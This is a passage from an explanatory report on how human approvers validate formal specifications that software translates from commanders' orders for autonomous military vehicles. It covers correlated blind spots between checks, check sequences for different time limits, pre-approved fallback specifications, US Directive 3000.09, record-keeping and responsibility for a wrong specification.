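| Misspoken order | some | no | some | some | some | The formula matches the order, so only someone who knows the purpose can object. |
| Unspoken constraint | some | no | no | some | some | Neither the order nor the formula mentions it, so someone has to think of it or see the vehicles break it. |

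Questions asked before translation matter for the last three rows, where the commander's order itself is the problem. They can't expose a translator's mistakes, because there is no formula yet.

No check can be relied on to catch a misspoken order or an unstated constraint, so the approver should ask who has reviewed the vehicles' permitted behaviour and whether any of them know something the planning team doesn't.

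A "yes" also depends heavily on the reviewer, since many people in the experiments approved wrong specifications.

### Why checks cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose an approver uses three checks, each of which misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent, 0.8% of errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three.

Now suppose that 10% of errors are of a kind that none of the three can detect. Each check still misses 20% overall, made up of this 10% and one ninth of the remaining 90%. If the checks are independent on the remaining errors, the share that gets past all three is

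`0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%`

| Number of checks | Errors missed by all, if independent | Errors missed by all, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

If 50 of 1,000 specifications are wrong, three independent checks that each miss 20% of the wrong ones would let through fewer than one on average. Three checks with the shared blind spot would let through about five, and adding more checks of the same kind would hardly change that. Testing each check separately doesn't reveal the problem, because each still misses 20%.

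Sources that agree can be convincing even when they are all wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy movement, so he authorised the snipers and machine-gun team to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. One incident can't show how often sources fail together, but an approver who relies on three passed checks faces a similar risk.

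The firing range is a blind spot of this kind if nobody on the planning team remembers it and the map doesn't show it. A second preview on the same map would add almost nothing, but a call to the officer in charge of the range would settle the matter. When there is time for only one more check, the approver should pick one that adds new information.

A unit can estimate how often its checks miss the same errors by planting wrong specifications during training and counting how many pass every check. If 12 out of 100 do, the combined miss rate is about 12%, even if multiplying the separate miss rates gives a different figure. The estimate will be too low if the people who plant the errors have the same blind spots as the reviewers.

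### When hours are available

With several hours, a unit can use every check:

1. The commander explains the purpose, constraints and preferences, and the operator briefs them back. Someone outside the planning team writes scenarios, including unacceptable ones, for the commander to judge.
2. The translator writes the formula. Software runs the automatic checks, compares the formula with a second translation and tests it on the scenarios.
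3. The operator compares the description with the order, clause by clause in both directions, and considers whether it is enough for the purpose.
4. The commander judges computed scenarios that separate the formula from its nearest alternatives.
5. The operator watches previews from several launch points and under several conditions. The people responsible for restricted areas watch too.
6. After the last edit, the team repeats the checks that the edit affects, and the approver signs that exact version.

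Automatic checks come early so that people don't spend time on formulas that no vehicle could satisfy. The description comes before the computed scenarios because omissions are common and a clause-by-clause comparison finds them quickly. Previews come last because they need a plan, and almost any correction can change the plan.

### When minutes are available

Ten minutes might allow one minute for questions about irreversible mistakes, one for translation and automatic checks, two for the description, two for up to four scenarios, two for a preview on an independent map, and two for a correction. These are planning figures, and some tools, such as the model checker in Lee and colleagues' study, are slower than these allow.

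This shorter sequence drops the outsider's scenarios and the varied previews, so the approver is more likely to miss unspoken constraints and errors that appear only from another launch point or in other weather. The approver can reduce the risk from these errors by limiting the approval to the conditions in the preview, such as one launch point and the next hour.

If even ten minutes is too long, the preview can be just a quick look at the route and targets on the map. The description should stay, because without it nobody compares the whole formula with the order.

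### Re-tasking in contact with the enemy

An operator whose vehicles are under fire may have less than a minute to give them a new task, which is too little time to validate a new formula. The operator should instead choose a pre-approved specification, such as a play that the unit has already put through the full set of checks, and fill in its settings.

Software then checks that the values are within the approved limits and that the task is feasible and doesn't conflict with any locked clause. The operator looks at the place on the map and reads one sentence about what the vehicles will do and when they will stop.

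The unit settled the logical operators, scope and standing constraints beforehand, so the likely errors are a wrong place, a wrong number or the wrong choice of specification. The operator should spend the available seconds checking for those.

### When to fall back on a pre-approved specification

Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how often it prevents an error. If 5% of specifications are wrong and a check catches half of the errors, it prevents an error in one of every 40 specifications, so it is worth doing if an error would do more than 40 times as much harm as the delay. A two-minute check may not be worth it before photographing a depot, but it usually will be before a strike near civilians.

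When there isn't time for the checks that a mission needs, the unit should fall back on a pre-approved specification if any of these is true:

- The vehicles may use force.
- They may enter an area with civilians or friendly troops, or cross a border.
- The operator may be unable to recall them, as when communications are intermittent.
- The order contains exceptions or conditions that nobody has tested with a scenario.

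An unarmed drone that photographs its own side of a river and has a reliable radio link can fly with fewer checks, because the operator can call it back.

Even the closest pre-approved specification may fit the situation badly. For example, "hold position" can be dangerous for vehicles under fire. A unit therefore needs several fallbacks, including one for withdrawal, and people who know when to use each. If none fits, the operator may have to control the vehicles directly or refuse the task.

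### What official rules require

The main US rule for weapons with autonomous functions is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The version described here took effect in January 2023. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. An approver should check whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text.

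| Subject | What the 2023 text requires | What it suggests for release |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | Systems complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If they can't, they stop or ask the operator. | A specification that permits force should state limits of time and place. |
| Interfaces | Trained operators can readily understand the interface, for example because it shows what they must do and what the system will do. | A bare formula is unlikely to be enough. |
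| Testing | Systems go through realistic testing, and later changes get tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. | A new version of the translator needs testing. |
| Renewed approval | Autonomous weapons that needed senior approval need it again if their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. | Approval for one theatre may not carry over to another. |

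The 2023 wording on confidence is softer than the 2012 original. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that testing once had to "ensure" that systems met these standards and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. He also notes that the new text adds a geographic limit to the time limit the original required, and allows for others.

The clause about intentions protects less against a wrong specification than it seems to, because software can stop at the edge of the intended area only if someone has entered the right area. If the translator put the wrong valley in the formula, the vehicles will finish the engagement there without requesting human input.

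The directive also governs weapon systems rather than single orders, and it has no procedure for comparing an order with a formula. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply to the four drones watching the river crossing if they were unarmed. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, need testing but not the special senior approval. According to Just Security, some weapons that can act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

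It is less clear whether a translator supplied as separate planning software is part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should explicitly include software that directs a force and can select and engage targets. A translator that only writes formulas might fall outside that definition, even though its output determines what the rest of the software does.

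Congress may add more detail. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill from June would require that operators can supervise and stop such systems, and that the systems record target selection data and logic. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026) reports that the first of five principles in the Japanese defence ministry's new Defense AI Vision is that humans hold judgment and responsibility. The ministry also repeated that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons with no human involvement. The principle makes a human answerable for releasing a specification but doesn't set out which checks that person should do.

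### Whether testing the translator can replace checking each order

There is a reasonable case for relying on tests before fielding rather than checking every order. Testers can try thousands of orders, with experts and without time pressure, whereas an operator gets a few minutes and may approve many of the wrong formulas. Checking every order also causes delay and false alarms. Programmers don't inspect the machine instructions every time a compiler translates their code, and an accurate translator of orders might deserve similar trust.

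But a compiler starts from a programming language with exact rules, while a translator starts from a spoken order. Testers can measure how often the translator turns "unless" into U, but they can't predict when a commander will forget to mention a firing range, or which of two mills the commander will mean.

Showing that translation errors are rare also takes many tests. Testers would need to see 2,995 orders translated without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, by the same arithmetic as for random previews. The result would hold only for orders like those tested. An update to the language model, a new set of place names or a different commander's way of speaking could change the rate.

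The offices that would oversee such tests may also lack staff or money. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the operational test office by two thirds.

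Testing can justify fewer checks for translation errors, especially on routine orders that resemble the test set. But neither testing nor an automatic acceptance threshold like the one Wang and colleagues use can replace the commander's judgment of whether the specification is good enough for the purpose.

The most sensible approach is to test the translator thoroughly before fielding it and use the results to decide how closely people must check each kind of order. For new orders that permit force, someone who knows what the commander intended should still examine what the specification allows.

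### What to record

A record lets the approver see which checks are missing, and lets investigators trace an error later. For the Line Bravo order, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order | The recording and a transcript, with the speaker and time |
| Formula | `hold W (over or task)`, with the definition of each proposition and the versions of the map and translator |
| Back-translation | "The vehicles hold position until a threat is over Line Bravo or new tasking arrives. If neither happens, they hold for the whole mission. Afterwards, this rule no longer restricts them." |
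| Scenarios and answers | A scout crosses and withdraws, and the vehicles do not hold again. The commander accepts this. |
| Edits | The operator replaced `hold U over`. The new formula also allows a day without a threat, and lets the vehicles leave when new tasking arrives. |
| Checks left out | Varied previews, because a threat might arrive within ten minutes |
| Approver | Name, role and time of approval |
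| Limits of approval | Until 18:00 or the first crossing, after which the vehicles follow a named fallback specification |

The limits matter because the formula does not constrain what the vehicles do after a crossing. The fallback must be on board before launch in case the radio link fails, and the model checker must also verify the switch to it.

The record should contain the words the operator saw, because a description regenerated after an accident might be clearer than the original. Software should also confirm that the formula on the vehicles is the one the approver signed.

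Keeping such records takes time, but software can fill in most of the entries. When in contact with the enemy, the operator might add only a spoken reason for choosing the specification and complete the rest afterwards.

### When to validate again

Any edit calls for repeating the checks it affects, but an unchanged formula can also stop matching the intent. A unit should validate it again in these cases:

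- The commander's purpose changes, as when the engineers move their bridge upstream.
- A new commander takes over and may mean something different by the same order.
- Someone changes the map, or new sensors change when a proposition such as `watch` is true.
- The launch point, weather or enemy behaviour falls outside the conditions that the team considered.
- An assumption turns out to be false, for instance because the road that was supposed to stay open is blocked.
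- The vehicles do something unexpected, even if it causes no harm.
- The approval expires.

Updating the translator doesn't change existing formulas, so pre-approved specifications remain valid if nobody translates them again. Updating the planner can change the routes, so new previews are needed.

If one of these changes happens during a mission, the vehicles need something safe to do while people check. The approver should decide beforehand whether the vehicles will continue, hold or switch to a fallback, because the link may be down when the decision is needed.

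### Who is responsible for a wrong specification

Suppose vehicles strike the wrong mill, even though the plan satisfied its specification at every step and the proof was correct. Under the 2023 directive, this would still be an "unintended engagement", because the term covers force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The proof shows that the planner followed the formula, but it does not show that the formula matched what the commander meant.

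One argument is that the person who authorised the strike is responsible, because that person chose to use the system and could have refused. A clear rule to this effect also gives approvers a reason to check carefully. Ramos took this view of his own decision and immediately told his commander that he himself was responsible, although every source available to him had supported the decision.

One objection to holding the approver responsible is that they may have had little control over the error. If the screen labelled the wrong building "the old mill", the operator had little chance of noticing, and punishing them would leave the faulty label in place for the next operator. The Defense Department's principles, which the directive includes, make personnel responsible for the development and deployment of AI as well as its use. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione,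 Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) likewise considers human control, limits on system design, and oversight throughout a system's life.

It helps to separate responsibility for the decision from fault for the error. The approver answers for the release in every case, while the record helps investigators find the fault:

- If the description gave the wrong building's coordinates and the operator approved them without looking, the operator was careless.
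- If the commander said "mill" and meant the granary, the mistake began with the order, though someone who knew the purpose might have caught it.
- If the software attached the commander's words to the wrong building, the fault lies with the people who built and tested it.
- If headquarters allowed 30 seconds to approve a new strike order and provided no fallback, much of the fault lies with whoever made that rule.
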